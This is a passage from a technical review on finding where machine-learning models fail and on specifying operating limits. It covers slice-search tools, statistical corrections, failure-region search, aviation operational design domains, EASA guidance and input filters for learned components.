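The drawback is that the list is long. For the false positive rate on the census data, DivExplorer returned 4,534 slices, each containing at least 5% of the records. Many differed only by a condition that had almost no effect on the divergence. After the tool removed slices in which some condition changed the divergence by no more than 5 percentage points, 40 were left.

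Pastor and colleagues compared their tool with Slice Finder on artificial data with 50,000 records and ten yes-or-no variables. They trained a classifier to answer "yes" when the variables a, b and c were all equal, then flipped the correct answer for half of the records where they were. The classifier was therefore wrong half of the time when a = b = c, and never otherwise. These are the resulting error rates:

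| Slice | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All records | 12.5% |
| a = 1 | 12.5% |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 25% |
| a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 | 50% |

No single variable reveals the problem, but two together double the error rate. DivExplorer ranked the two correct slices (all three variables 0, or all three 1) at the top. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned the six slices in which two of the three variables have the same value, such as a = 1 and b = 1. These slices already met its threshold for reporting, so it never added the third condition. It found the correct slices when Pastor and colleagues raised the effect-size threshold to 1.65, but a user who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know to do this.

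A filter built on this mistake would block every input. At least two of any three yes-or-no values must be equal, so the six slices together cover all possible inputs. The correct slices cover only a quarter of them.

A small user study supports this. Pastor and colleagues planted a bias against defendants over 45 charged with misdemeanours, then asked 35 students, divided into four groups, to find it using the output of different tools. In the DivExplorer group, 89% named the right slice or one of its two conditions. Most of the Slice Finder group named only one condition. These percentages are very rough because the groups were so small.

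### FreaAI's trees and intervals

Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer all divide numeric variables into ranges before they search, which can split a failing region between two ranges or hide it in a wide one. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool that chooses the ranges based on where the model fails. The tool needs only labelled test data and the model's answers, and it uses two methods.

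Ackerman and colleagues train a small decision tree on each set of one, two or three input variables to predict whether the model's answer is right. They ignore the tree's overall accuracy and keep the branches where wrong answers are unusually common. Each of these branches defines a slice of the input space, and the thresholds along the branch are the slice's limits.

The other tool looks at one numeric variable at a time. It starts with the shortest interval that contains, for example, 90% of the records, then shrinks it to contain 85%. If the model's accuracy inside the interval falls, the tool has found a narrower range where the model does worse. If accuracy rises, the model must do worse in at least one of the two ends just cut off, so the tool checks those. It later removes the densest range from the data and repeats the process on what remains.

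Ackerman and colleagues trained random forests for seven prediction tasks and ran FreaAI on each. For the census model, FreaAI found a group of 141 people for whom accuracy was 67%, compared with 85% overall. These people worked 40 to 43 hours a week for one category of employer. Slice Finder and DivExplorer were also tested on random forests trained on the same census data, so we can compare what the three tools found.

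| Tool | Slice | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Married | 14,065 of about 30,000 | Effect size 0.58 |
| Slice Finder | Wives | 1,406 of about 30,000 | Effect size 0.46 |
| FreaAI | Aged 33 to 64 | 8,538 of 14,653 | 80% accuracy |
| FreaAI | Aged 33 to 64, working 41 to 99 hours a week | 3,019 of 14,653 | 75% accuracy |
| FreaAI | "Relationship" category 5 | 692 of 14,653 | 70% accuracy |
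| DivExplorer | Married, professional occupation | 7% of 45,222 | False positive rate 43 points above average |
| DivExplorer | Unmarried, aged 28 or under, working at most 40 hours a week, no capital gains | 17% of 45,222 | False negative rate 61 points above average |

FreaAI's category 5 is probably wives, since it makes up 4.7% of the records, as wives do in Slice Finder's data. So the tools partly agree even though the researchers trained their models separately. The last row seems to contradict the others because it concerns a different kind of error. The model misses most of the young unmarried people with high incomes. There are presumably few of them, so these errors have little effect on accuracy for unmarried people. Whether this group counts as a failing region depends on how much it matters to miss someone with a high income.

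FreaAI may also find several thousand slices, which often share records, according to *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023). Anyone who wants a filter still has to decide which slices to combine.

### Why a slice found by search looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has an error rate of exactly 10% everywhere, so it has no failing regions. A slice of 100 records will contain about 10 errors, but some slices will have more by chance. Among 1,000 separate slices of this size, there is an 86% chance that at least one contains 20 or more errors. If one does, a search for the worst slice will return a slice whose measured error rate is at least double the true rate.

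Measured error rates are usually too high even for slices that really are bad, because the search tends to choose those that chance also made look worse. This effect is strongest for small slices and long searches.

Statistical tests are supposed to guard against this. For each slice, FreaAI calculates a p-value, the chance that a random draw of the same number of test records would contain at least as many errors. In one slice of 21 loan applicants, the model gave 14 correct answers, where about 16 would be expected. A random draw does at least this badly about 19% of the time, so the tool rejected the slice. It would have accepted the slice if the model had given 12 or fewer correct answers, because the p-value would then have been below 5%.

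A 5% limit is reasonable for one slice chosen in advance, but not for thousands. If we test all 9,100 two-condition slices in a table with 14 variables, about 455 will pass by chance even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. On the German credit data, which had only 300 test records and about 70 errors, FreaAI's trees produced 639 candidate slices, of which 185 passed. Many of these must have contained the same errors, and we can't tell how many would pass again on new applicants. Ackerman and colleagues call the test an initial sanity check and leave correcting for multiple tests to later work.

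The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. With 9,100 tests, the p-value must be below 0.0000055. The slice with 150 errors in 500 records passes easily, because chance alone would produce about 50, give or take 7. But a slice of 100 records needs 26 errors to pass. If the model's true error rate there is 20%, twice the average, the slice has only about a 9% chance of passing. The correction removes nearly all false alarms, but also most of the small slices that are moderately bad.

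Slice Finder uses a more flexible method called alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for the risk of false alarms. Each test uses part of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. The method aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries. It suits an interactive tool because the number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Slice Finder tests large slices first and risks its whole allowance each time, on the assumption that most real problems will turn up early. Chung and colleagues report that alpha-investing did slightly better than the standard corrections, but this isn't strong evidence because their description of the results contradicts itself. At one point they say that Bonferroni's method is conservative and has a high rate of false discoveries.

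Other tools rely at least partly on a minimum slice size. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines one with a limit on the p-value. Sagadeeva and Boehm make no correction in SliceLine, and argue that large minimum sizes and human inspection make false discoveries unlikely. This holds for small slices in the example with 10,000 records, where a slice of 100 records would need 63 errors to score above 0, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The argument is weaker for smaller datasets. With 1,000 records and the same average error, the minimum size is 32 records, and a slice of that size needs only 9 errors. About 3 in every 1,000 such slices would have that many by chance.

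Corrections help us choose which slices to believe, but they don't adjust the measured error rates, so a slice can pass the strictest test and still have a true error rate well below the measured one. We can get a better estimate by measuring the slice again on held-out data, records that weren't used in the search. Suppose we search 5,000 of the 10,000 records and hold out the rest. The 500-record slice will have about 250 records in the held-out half. If the model is wrong on 75 of them, its true error rate in the slice is probably between 24% and 36%. If the slice only looked bad by chance, its measured error rate will fall back to around 10%.

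Holding out data also makes the correction much milder, because if we search thousands of slices but test only the ten worst on the second half, we need to correct for ten tests instead of thousands. However, each half contains fewer records. A slice of 100 records leaves about 50 for the second measurement, and 10 errors among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 34%. The held-out records can also be used only once. If the engineer looks at the results, adjusts the search and measures again on the same records, those records have become part of the search. FreaAI uses the same test records to find slices and to judge them, so it still needs a separate held-out set, even though the model never saw those test records in training.

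### Regions that slice search can't see

Pastor and colleagues prove that DivExplorer's search is complete, and Sagadeeva and Boehm describe SliceLine's as exact. Both claims mean that the tool finds every qualifying slice in its dataset. Either tool can still miss failing regions among the inputs the model might receive.

The most obvious gap is small regions, which the minimum size excludes. By default, SliceLine ignores any region with less than 1% of the records. In a dataset of 10,000, that minimum is 100 records, but a region that holds one record in a thousand has only 10. In a dataset of 192 million, the minimum would be 1.9 million. Lowering the minimum doesn't help much. DivExplorer can go down to 1% of the German credit data, but that is only 10 people, too few for us to learn much from their error rate.

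This is a problem because failures tend to be concentrated where data are sparse, as the first section explained. Slice search can find common groups that the model handles badly, such as the married people in the census data. It is much worse at finding strange behaviour in regions with few or no records. A solver can search those regions as well as any others.

Slices also fit diagonal strips as badly as other boxes do. Every simple slice that crosses such a strip contains mostly correct answers, so none may look bad enough to report. Ackerman and colleagues say that FreaAI may miss slices. More generally, an empty list from any of these tools doesn't show that the model has no failing region. Showing that no region violates a given property requires a proof.

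### Growing a region from one failing test

An engineer with a property to check needs no labels, so they can run tests on whichever inputs are most informative without waiting for data.

Huang and colleagues start from a single failing input and look for the edges of the region around it. They move a fixed distance in some direction and run the program. If it fails again, they keep going. If it gives a correct answer, they have left the region, so they turn back with half the step. Once they are back among the failures, they halve the step again and move outwards, getting steadily closer to the edge.

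We can try this on the two-tree model, which fails when x1 is from 4 to 7 and x2 is at least 6. We start at x1 = 5 and x2 = 8 and increase x1 in steps of 1. The model fails at 6 but not at 7. We go back to 6.5 and then forward to 6.75, and it fails at both. The next step takes us to 7 again, where it doesn't fail. We then try 6.875 and 6.9375, and it fails at both. After seven runs, we know there is an edge between 6.9375 and 7. Repeating this in the other three directions gives a box that is almost exactly right, without any knowledge of the trees.

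With more inputs, there are more directions to try. The basic version moves up and down along each input, which takes 14 directions for seven inputs. Another version adds a diagonal for every combination of up and down across the seven inputs, for 142 directions in total. Each edge point can then serve as a new starting point. A third version varies the directions during the search.

Huang and colleagues initially assume a single failing region that is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing inputs stays inside it. For the stricter property from the section on growing boxes, the two-tree model's failures form an L, which isn't convex. A convex outline around the L includes a harmless triangle with an area of 9, compared with a harmless area of 18 in the smallest box around it.

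If the region is convex, the error goes the other way, because the edge points are all failing inputs and the shape they span lies entirely within the region, missing a bit of it. Six points evenly spaced around a circular region would miss 17% of the failures. A filter on that shape would refuse no harmless inputs but would let some failures through, whereas the boxes that Sato and colleagues grow with a solver would refuse some harmless inputs but let no failures through. An engineer could widen the shape slightly, but couldn't know how much is enough without a proof. The search also can't reveal a separate failing region elsewhere. Huang and colleagues tested their method on simulated regions and ordinary numerical programs with deliberate faults, not on learned models.

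### Learning rules that predict failure

Another option is to run many tests and train a second model to predict when the system fails. Alhazen, a tool that Kampmann and colleagues published in 2020, does this for programs that read structured text. It starts from a failing input, uses a grammar to break it into parts, and trains a decision tree to predict failure from features of those parts. It then generates new inputs to test the tree's conditions, runs the program on them, and retrains the tree. Kampmann and colleagues tested Alhazen on ordinary programs, including the text-search tool grep.

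*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to systems with numeric inputs. A failure model is a set of readable rules describing which inputs will make the system fail. The method assumes that each test produces a number measuring how far the system was from the line between passing and failing, and on which side. For a house-price model that must never predict below 50,000, this number could be the predicted price minus 50,000.

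1. Run the system on random inputs, which use up half of the initial budget of tests.
2. If failures are rare, create more test inputs between neighbouring failing ones (or between passing ones, if those are rarer) and run the system on these too.
3. Train a model on the results, use it to choose or judge further tests, and retrain it as results come in.
4. Learn if-then rules from all the tests.

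Jodat and colleagues tried two versions of step 3. In one, the trained model estimates the border between passing and failing inputs, and new tests concentrate near it. In the other, the trained model acts as a surrogate, meaning its predictions replace some of the runs. If a prediction is still a clear pass or failure after allowing for the model's usual error, the method accepts it and skips the run. Otherwise, the method runs the real system. They used several kinds of surrogate at once and always relied on the one that was most accurate at the time.

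The surrogate version worked best. On average, its rules classified 83% of inputs correctly. Of the inputs they flagged, 72% failed (precision), and they flagged 88% of all failures (recall). These results were significantly better than those from testing near the border, random testing, and a method adapted from one for structured inputs.

Jodat and colleagues studied four benchmark models of control systems, an aircraft autopilot, and a system that manages network traffic, none of which was a learned model. Surrogates make sense for these systems because a single run can take a long time. A tree ensemble produces an output almost immediately, so an engineer could run it on millions of inputs and learn the rules from the results.

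The accuracy figures are worse than they look if the rules are used as a filter. A recall of 88% means that about one failure in eight gets through. Precision depends on how common failures are. The three averages are consistent with a test set in which about 37% of inputs fail and the rules wrongly flag about 20% of the rest. If only 1% of inputs failed in use, the same rules would refuse about 21% of all inputs, and only about 4% of the refused inputs would have failed. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over many requirements, but it shows why results from tests that deliberately include many failures can't be applied directly to normal use.

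Jodat and colleagues instead wanted to identify tests that fail because the input makes no sense, like the houses with living rooms larger than the whole building. One rule for the autopilot covers flights in which the pilot points the nose steeply down and gives the engine almost no power for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft then doesn't reach the required altitude in time, but this isn't the autopilot's fault. The aircraft's handbook confirms that climbing requires enough power and a nose that isn't pointing down.

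The rule for the network system is more useful in practice. It predicts unacceptable quality if the combined traffic in three high-priority classes exceeds 75% of their total capacity. A filter could check this sum directly, although no small set of boxes could describe the region exactly, because its border depends on the sum. An expert on the system agreed that no design could cope with such traffic, so the rule describes a limit within which the network has to operate rather than a fault to repair.

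## How are the operating limits of a learned component specified?

The rule about network traffic describes conditions that no design could handle. Engineers use an operational design domain (ODD) to write down such conditions in advance, rather than discover them through failed tests.

### From road vehicles to aircraft

The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) traces it to SAE J3016, the standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a road-vehicle definition that covers surroundings, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a manufacturer might allow an automated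 driving system only on motorways in daylight. ISO 34503, published in 2023, standardises how to specify such conditions.

An operational design domain (ODD) usually has two parts, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The first lists the parameters, such as a car's speed, and their ranges. The second describes how the parameters restrict each other, such as how a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. The second part is much harder to write, especially when the relationships involve complicated factors such as weather.

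Aviation engineers already had a similar concept, the flight envelope, which states the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. Kaakai and colleagues start from the conditions for the whole aircraft and assign each system the subset in which it must function. They argue that aviation can't simply adopt the road standards, because its regulators work differently and demand stricter assurance. Their approach also starts from the data a component may receive, while road-vehicle developers usually start from scenarios, such as driving at night in the rain. The aviation approach better suits a model that takes a table of numbers.

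### Conditions in the world and numbers in the model

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature or dust. Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude. System health parameters cover whether the component must keep working when, say, a sensor fails.

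Operating limits may include conditions that the model does not receive as inputs. Torens and Gupta (2025) mention operation between 10 am and 2 pm as a possible constraint, along with limits on altitude, lighting and weather. If the model receives only camera images, limits on pixel values cannot express the time constraint, but the system could check it with a clock.

The house-price model has the same problem. Its developers could require that the house be from the area and period the sales records cover. But a house in another city can have the same seven numbers as one in the records, so checking those numbers can't reveal the difference. Somebody has to supply the location separately or make sure only local houses reach the model.

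An operational design domain (ODD) needs to list both the conditions in the world under which the component may operate and the limits on the model's inputs. An input can be within its limits even when the conditions are not met. For example, if an altitude sensor gets stuck at a permitted value, such as 500 metres, every reading will be within the limits even when the true altitude is not.

### Sorting the data for a take-off model

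Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a learned component for take-off. It must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). The component consists of a model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In the example, too few take-offs below sea level have been recorded to train the model on them, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 feet. The component must still handle the lower altitudes, for instance by using an input filter that sends those inputs to other software as a fallback.

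They then sort the inputs that may arrive in operation into categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct and inside the ODD | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the component |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet, for the model |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the design must handle | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet, for the component |
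| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that shouldn't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet, for the model |
| Inlier | An error has moved an outside value inside | 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside only because the ODD omits a relevant parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

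(Their written definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. All their examples have two.)

A range for each parameter isn't always enough to exclude infeasible inputs. Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are both permitted values, but the combination is infeasible, and only a rule about the two together can exclude it.

Inliers and novelties are harder to detect because they look like nominal data. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sensors to detect inliers. They doubt that any monitor can recognise novelties, because engineers who could detect the missing condition would already have made it a parameter. In the last example, the missing parameter is air temperature. The Mach number at a given speed is lower in warm air, so an ordinary-looking input can correspond to a different Mach number than it did in training.

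Sometimes a valid input falls outside a limit because the limit is wrong. For example, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers forgot about these aircraft, they will discover the missing requirement only when cargo aircraft start using the component.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so the usual estimate adds up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, with a cautious margin. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), published by Airbus Helicopters, describes a model that estimates the weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The model receives each parameter at 25 moments half a second apart, 350 numbers in total.

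The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes the moments in order, but its limits are the kind one would write for a table with 350 columns. Valot and colleagues specify these limits in three steps.

1. Give each parameter a lowest and a highest value, which apply at all 25 moments.
2. Narrow these limits where the datasets contain too few examples or the model performs badly.
3. Write the result as a set of rules. If an input breaks the limits, the component marks its output as invalid.

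In one example rule, the output is invalid if the first parameter is below one threshold and the tenth is above another. This excludes only one corner of the permitted box. If the limits were just a separate range for each parameter, the engineers would have to reject every low value of the first parameter or every high value of the tenth.

The validity flag matters because the last step of the model forces every estimate to lie between the helicopter's empty operating weight and its maximum take-off weight. Even an absurd input therefore produces a plausible weight, and checking whether the output is in range can never reveal the problem. For the same reason, the estimate for an overloaded helicopter can't exceed the permitted maximum.

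Ranges that apply to each moment separately also don't limit how values change over time. A record in which the altitude jumps from 0 to 6,000 metres in half a second satisfies an altitude range of 0 to 6,000 metres. An engineer could add a rule that limits the difference between consecutive values, but this rule would again involve more than one number.

The limits also define the inputs that a proof must cover. Valot and colleagues require that no calculation inside the network exceed its specified range for any permitted input. They use interval bound propagation, which calculates the possible range of each layer's values from the range of the previous layer's, so it needs limits on the inputs to begin.

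The average error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the required 3%, with 99% confidence that it is below 2%. A low average doesn't rule out large errors in some region. The model could have an average error of almost 24% in a region with 5% of the take-offs and still meet the requirement, if the error elsewhere were 1.9%. The second step above is supposed to find and exclude such regions, but it needs a search like those in the previous section.

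### What each form of limit can express

The simplest written limit is a data schema, which lists each column's type, its permitted categories, and whether a value may be missing. In housing data, a schema would reject a record whose condition is "blue" or whose floor area is blank. Many schemas can also specify a range for each numeric column, and together these ranges define a box of permitted values.

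Setting a separate range for each input can exclude harmless inputs along with the ones that fail. In the two-tree model with its original property, the failing region has x1 from 4 to 7 and x2 at 6 or above, an area of 12 out of 100. The largest box that avoids this region contains everything with x2 below 6, an area of 60, so accepting only inputs in that box would also refuse 28 units of harmless area. A rule with two conditions, "refuse if x1 is from 4 to 7 and x2 is at least 6", refuses only the 12 units that fail.

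A convex polytope is a region with flat sides and no dents or holes. It is defined by a list of inequalities, each comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a number. The limit on combined network traffic and the rule that a living room can't be larger than the house are both inequalities of this kind. Separate ranges for each input can't express either one exactly. But a polytope can't exclude a notch in the middle of an edge, so the largest polytope for the two-tree model also has an area of 60.

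Engineers can get around this by combining several boxes or polytopes, or by adding rules that exclude particular combinations, but someone has to know which combinations to exclude. The remaining forms in this table get that information from data.

| Form | What it can express | What it takes to check one input |
|---|---|---|
| Data schema | Types, categories, missing values | One look-up per column |
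| Separate ranges | One box | Two comparisons per variable |
| Rules over several variables | Any combination that someone has thought of | Evaluating each rule |
| Convex polytope | Sloping limits, but no holes or dents | One weighted sum per side |
| Kernel region | Curves, holes and separate pieces | A comparison with every stored record |
| Support-vector region | Similar shapes | A comparison with some of the records |
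| Probabilistic description | How often each combination occurs | No yes-or-no answer unless someone sets a cut-off |

The first four have a practical advantage because an expert can read a limit and object to it. For example, a pilot can judge "altitude at most 6,000 metres" but not a formula built from hundreds of thousands of flight records.

### Learning limits from data

The easiest way to learn the limits is to take the smallest and largest recorded value of each variable, as Sato and colleagues did for the house-price model. The convex hull, which is the smallest convex polytope containing all the records, usually fits the data more closely. Both methods include any gaps between the records within the limits.

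Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) instead build the region in five steps from kernels, which are bell-shaped functions that peak at a recorded point and fall towards zero away from it.

1. Set aside some of the records that belong in the ODD and remove near-duplicates from the rest.
2. Place a kernel on each remaining record. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record, and isolated records get narrow kernels so that they don't extend the region far.
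3. Combine the kernels into one score. If two records give a point scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.
4. If any records are known to lie outside the ODD, shrink the kernels near them until their scores are low enough.
5. Use the records from step 1 to choose the lowest score that the filter will accept.

The last step sets the cut-off score below which inputs are refused. With 99 reserved records and a permitted refusal rate of 10%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of their scores. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of refusal. The user can therefore choose the coverage almost directly, as long as the inputs in use resemble the data. The method does not guarantee a limit on how many inputs from outside the ODD are accepted.

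Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial regions whose true shape they knew. The table shows the overlap between the learned and true regions, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The box figures are for the smallest box around each true shape and follow from the shapes' definitions. The other figures come from tests with 1,000 records.

| True region | Smallest box | Convex hull | Kernel region |
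|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with a small hole | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Two separate discs | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Curved band | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The kernel region is far better for the discs and the band. For the ring, the hull scores slightly higher because the hole is small, but the hull accepts the entire hole. The kernel region excludes most of the hole but accepts a thin margin around the true edges. If the hole contains dangerous conditions, the kernel region is the better choice.

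Christensen and colleagues also compared how well different methods rank points by whether they belong to the region, where 1 is a perfect score. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data and describes it with a subset of the records, the support vectors. It scored 0.997 on the two discs but only 0.337 on the curved band, where the kernel method scored 0.970. The low score may be partly due to how they chose the support vector machine's settings. A related method, support vector data description, makes the same decisions with this type of kernel. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping clouds, beat the kernel method on all five regions tested. Their main argument for the kernel method is that it gives the same region whatever order the records come in and has mathematical properties that are useful in a safety case; they don't claim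 it is the most accurate.

The cut-off matters more as the number of variables grows. On a region with five variables, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 accepted 86% of the test points outside the region, because many small contributions from distant kernels added up. With a cut-off set from reserved records, the method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points on this region and two others.

The most realistic test used prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the part that recommends climbing or descending, Christensen and colleagues built a region from 622,110 recorded states. With the cut-off set to refuse 10% of similar records, over 99% of the test points that the region accepted were inside the known ODD. But the region accepted only 59% of the test points inside the ODD, and for the part that handles turns the figure was 46%, because the records didn't cover large parts of the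 ODD. A filter based on these regions would rarely accept a forbidden state, but it would refuse many permitted ones if they ever occurred.

In another test, Christensen and colleagues excluded states in which the two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the other records accepted 55% of test points from the excluded region. The kernel region accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when the method also received examples of excluded states. A rule stating the two conditions would accept none. Learned limits are useful when nobody can state the rule, and Christensen and colleagues say theirs complement expert-written exclusions rather than replace them.

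### Describing how often conditions occur

The limits described so far specify which inputs are permitted, but not how often each occurs. Wiesbrock shows why frequency matters for testing. Suppose an image classifier is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Both test sets are within the ODD, but neither matches the proportions in use. If users photograph four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy in use will be 90.7%.

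Wiesbrock proposes dividing the ODD into classes and assigning a probability to each. Because listing the probability of every combination would be infeasible, the engineer gives the frequency of each characteristic separately and describes the dependencies with functions (for example, that low temperatures are more common in winter). Software then calculates the probability of each combination, which can be only as accurate as the stated dependencies.

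This description makes it possible to say how many random tests are enough. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate that the engineer expects. The required number of tests is

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here, a and b depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and approving a bad one. Both are about 1.645 if each risk is 5%. To show that a system fails in at most 1% of cases when we expect 0.5%, we need about 3,130 tests. For a limit of one failure in a million and an expected rate of half that, we need about 32 million tests.

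Adding up the probabilities of the refused classes gives the share of inputs that a filter will send to the fallback. The probabilities alone aren't enough to decide which classes to refuse, because a component may have to handle rare inputs. An obstacle detector, for example, has to handle a person on a railway track.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

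EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

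The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing the industry's own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Valot and colleagues list it as open for consultation in 2025, and in 2026 they still called it ongoing. They follow its draft process, which makes the ODD part of the component's requirements, alongside performance, stability and robustness. Their helicopter also has a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the detector is trained without labels, a kind of model the draft doesn't yet cover.

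In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators might ask applicants. They cover the boundaries of the intended domain, prohibited uses, whether the tests include normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect worsening performance or changes in the data after deployment. EASA recommends asking about operational limits and monitoring before discussing the details of approval. Torens and Gupta summarise the certification guidance as requiring operators to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training data.

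None of these questions determines whether the limits should be ranges, rules or something learned. Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aviation standards had no rigorous process for developing and validating the operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still treats how to derive an ODD as an open question and offers processes for doing so, with collision avoidance as the example.

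### Counting records in cells

Once the limits are set, the developer has to show that the data cover the domain inside them. EASA has suggested dividing the domain into cells and checking the density of data in each. For the take-off model, we could split altitude and Mach number into ten intervals each, which gives 100 cells. If a cell is empty, the developer needs to collect more data or narrow the limits.

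The method becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With ten intervals for each of 14 parameters, there are 10^14 cells. A fleet that recorded a million take-offs a day would need about 274,000 years to collect as many records as there are cells. This count treats each of the helicopter's parameters as a single number, but together they contain 350 numbers, which would give 10^350 cells.

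The computation is feasible because a program can work out which cell each record belongs to and store only the occupied cells, which can't outnumber the records. But nearly all cells will be empty, however good the dataset is. Some are empty because the combination is impossible, some because it is rare, and some because the developers forgot to collect it. We can't tell from the count which reason applies to a given cell.

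One record per cell would also be far too few to check the model's accuracy. If the model answers all 300 test records in a cell correctly, that suggests an error rate below about 1% there. Testing every cell this way would take 30,000 labelled records for 100 cells, which may be feasible, and 3 × 10^16 for 10^14 cells.

Checking two parameters at a time takes less work. Fourteen parameters form 91 pairs, so with 100 cells for each pair there are only 9,100 cells to fill. This check would reveal, for example, that the data contain no low-altitude take-offs at high speed, but it would miss a gap that appears only when three parameters take particular values together. The empty boxes that Varshney and colleagues gave their solver can describe such a gap, because each can restrict up to three variables. An engineer could also turn these boxes into refusal rules.

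Coarser cells are another option, but a coarse cell can hide a failing region among plenty of good data. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. Dividing them this way would require knowing where the model fails.

### Data don't show where the model is right

Every method that learns limits from training data identifies where data exist, which may not be where the model is right. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a learned ODD will include any unsafe conditions in the records and leave out any safe conditions the records lack.

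Earlier examples show both errors. The census model in the Slice Finder experiments did noticeably worse on married people, but they made up nearly half of the data, so any limit based on density would include them. The house-price model violated two of its three properties within the range of its own training data. In the collision-avoidance test, however, the learned region excluded 41% of the permitted test points only because no recorded flight had come near them.

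Limits based on data are still useful because there is no data outside them to measure the model's accuracy. The model can still fail inside them, so someone has to look for failures there with a solver or a slice search. They may then narrow the limits, as Valot and colleagues do where their model performs badly.

Narrowing the limits creates a second kind of circularity. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% everywhere, and we divide its domain into 100 cells with 20 test records each. By chance, about 13 cells will contain four or more errors. If we exclude those cells and calculate the error rate from the remaining test records, it will be about 8.1%, even though the model's true error rate inside the new limits is still 10%. As with slices, the final error rate has to come from held-out records.

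Limits also need revision once the component is in use. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse the outliers found in operation, since some, like the fast cargo aircraft, should have been inside the ODD from the start. This works only if the system records the inputs it refuses. To widen the limits safely, developers also need the correct answers for those inputs, such as the helicopter's actual weight, so someone must record these answers even when a fallback handles the refused cases.

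## Can an input filter enforce limits that have been written down?

An input filter can enforce any limit that it can calculate from the values it receives. The two-tree model violates its original property when x1 is from 4 to 7 and x2 is at least 6, and a filter can refuse those inputs with three comparisons. Being sure that the filter stops every violation is harder, because the boxes it refuses come from a proof whose assumptions the running system has to meet.

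Blocking a region works only because a fixed model repeats its mistakes. As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on that input. If a model keeps learning while in use, its failing regions can move after the engineer has written the filter.

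### What has to hold for a guarantee

The filter must refuse every input that the proof didn't cover. This includes inputs outside the domain and any that the engineer excluded from the solver's search. For example, if the engineer excluded records in which the living room is larger than the house, a typing error could still produce such a record, and the proof wouldn't limit the model's output for it. The filter must therefore also apply every rule that the engineer used to narrow the search.

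The filter must also round its inputs the same way the model does. If only the model rounds to 32 bits, an input with x1 = 5 and x2 = 5.99999999 passes the filter, but the model treats x2 as exactly 6 and violates the property. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) mentions the effects of this kind of computer arithmetic as a concern but does not address them. The easiest solution is to convert each input once and pass the converted value to both the filter and the model.

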